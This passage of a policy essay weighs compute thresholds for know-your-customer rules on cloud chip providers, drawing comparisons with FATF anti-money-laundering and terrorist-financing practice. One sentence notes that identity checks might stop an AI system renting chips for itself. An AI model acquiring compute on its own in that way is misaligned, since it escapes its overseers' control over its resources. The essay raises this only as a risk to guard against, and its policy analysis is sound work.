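The main objection to all these proposals is that scale is a poor proxy for danger. A 10^26 threshold would not cover the 1,000-chip company even if it were building a tool for designing toxins. Egan and Heim accept that some models trained with little computing already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons, or make targeted cyberattacks easier. More efficient training methods would add to the problem. If they halved the computing needed for a model every year, one that took 10^26 operations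 today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years, too few to trigger even the first warning.

They reply that the scheme targets a particular danger. General-purpose models usually become more capable with more computing, and nobody can reliably predict which dangerous abilities the next model will have, so the government should at least know who is building it. Checking every customer equally would burden the industry and collect too much information to be useful. Governments could use other safeguards against dangerous small models, and could lower the threshold as training became more efficient.

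This is a good reason to set a threshold, but a weak reason to assume that every customer below it is safe. The 1,000-chip company avoids full checks because examining every customer of its size would cost too much, not because anyone has assessed what it is building. FATF's early examples of "low risk" were ambiguous in the same way, since some payments counted as low-risk only because they were small.

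Terrorist financing is a closer comparison than money laundering, because size is a poor guide to risk there too and banks check every customer's name against official lists. Compute providers could do the same, which is the case for adding light checks on customers below the threshold. A basic identity check might also stop an AI system from renting chips for itself, a possibility that Egan and Heim raise in a footnote.

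Light checks would apply to students, small companies and researchers abroad. Their business is worth so little that a nervous provider would rather lose it than take a risk, so a short, fixed list of checks would suit them better than requiring the provider to judge their risk. If the list required only a name, one official document and a search of the sanctions lists, the provider would have no reason to ask a student for a utility bill.
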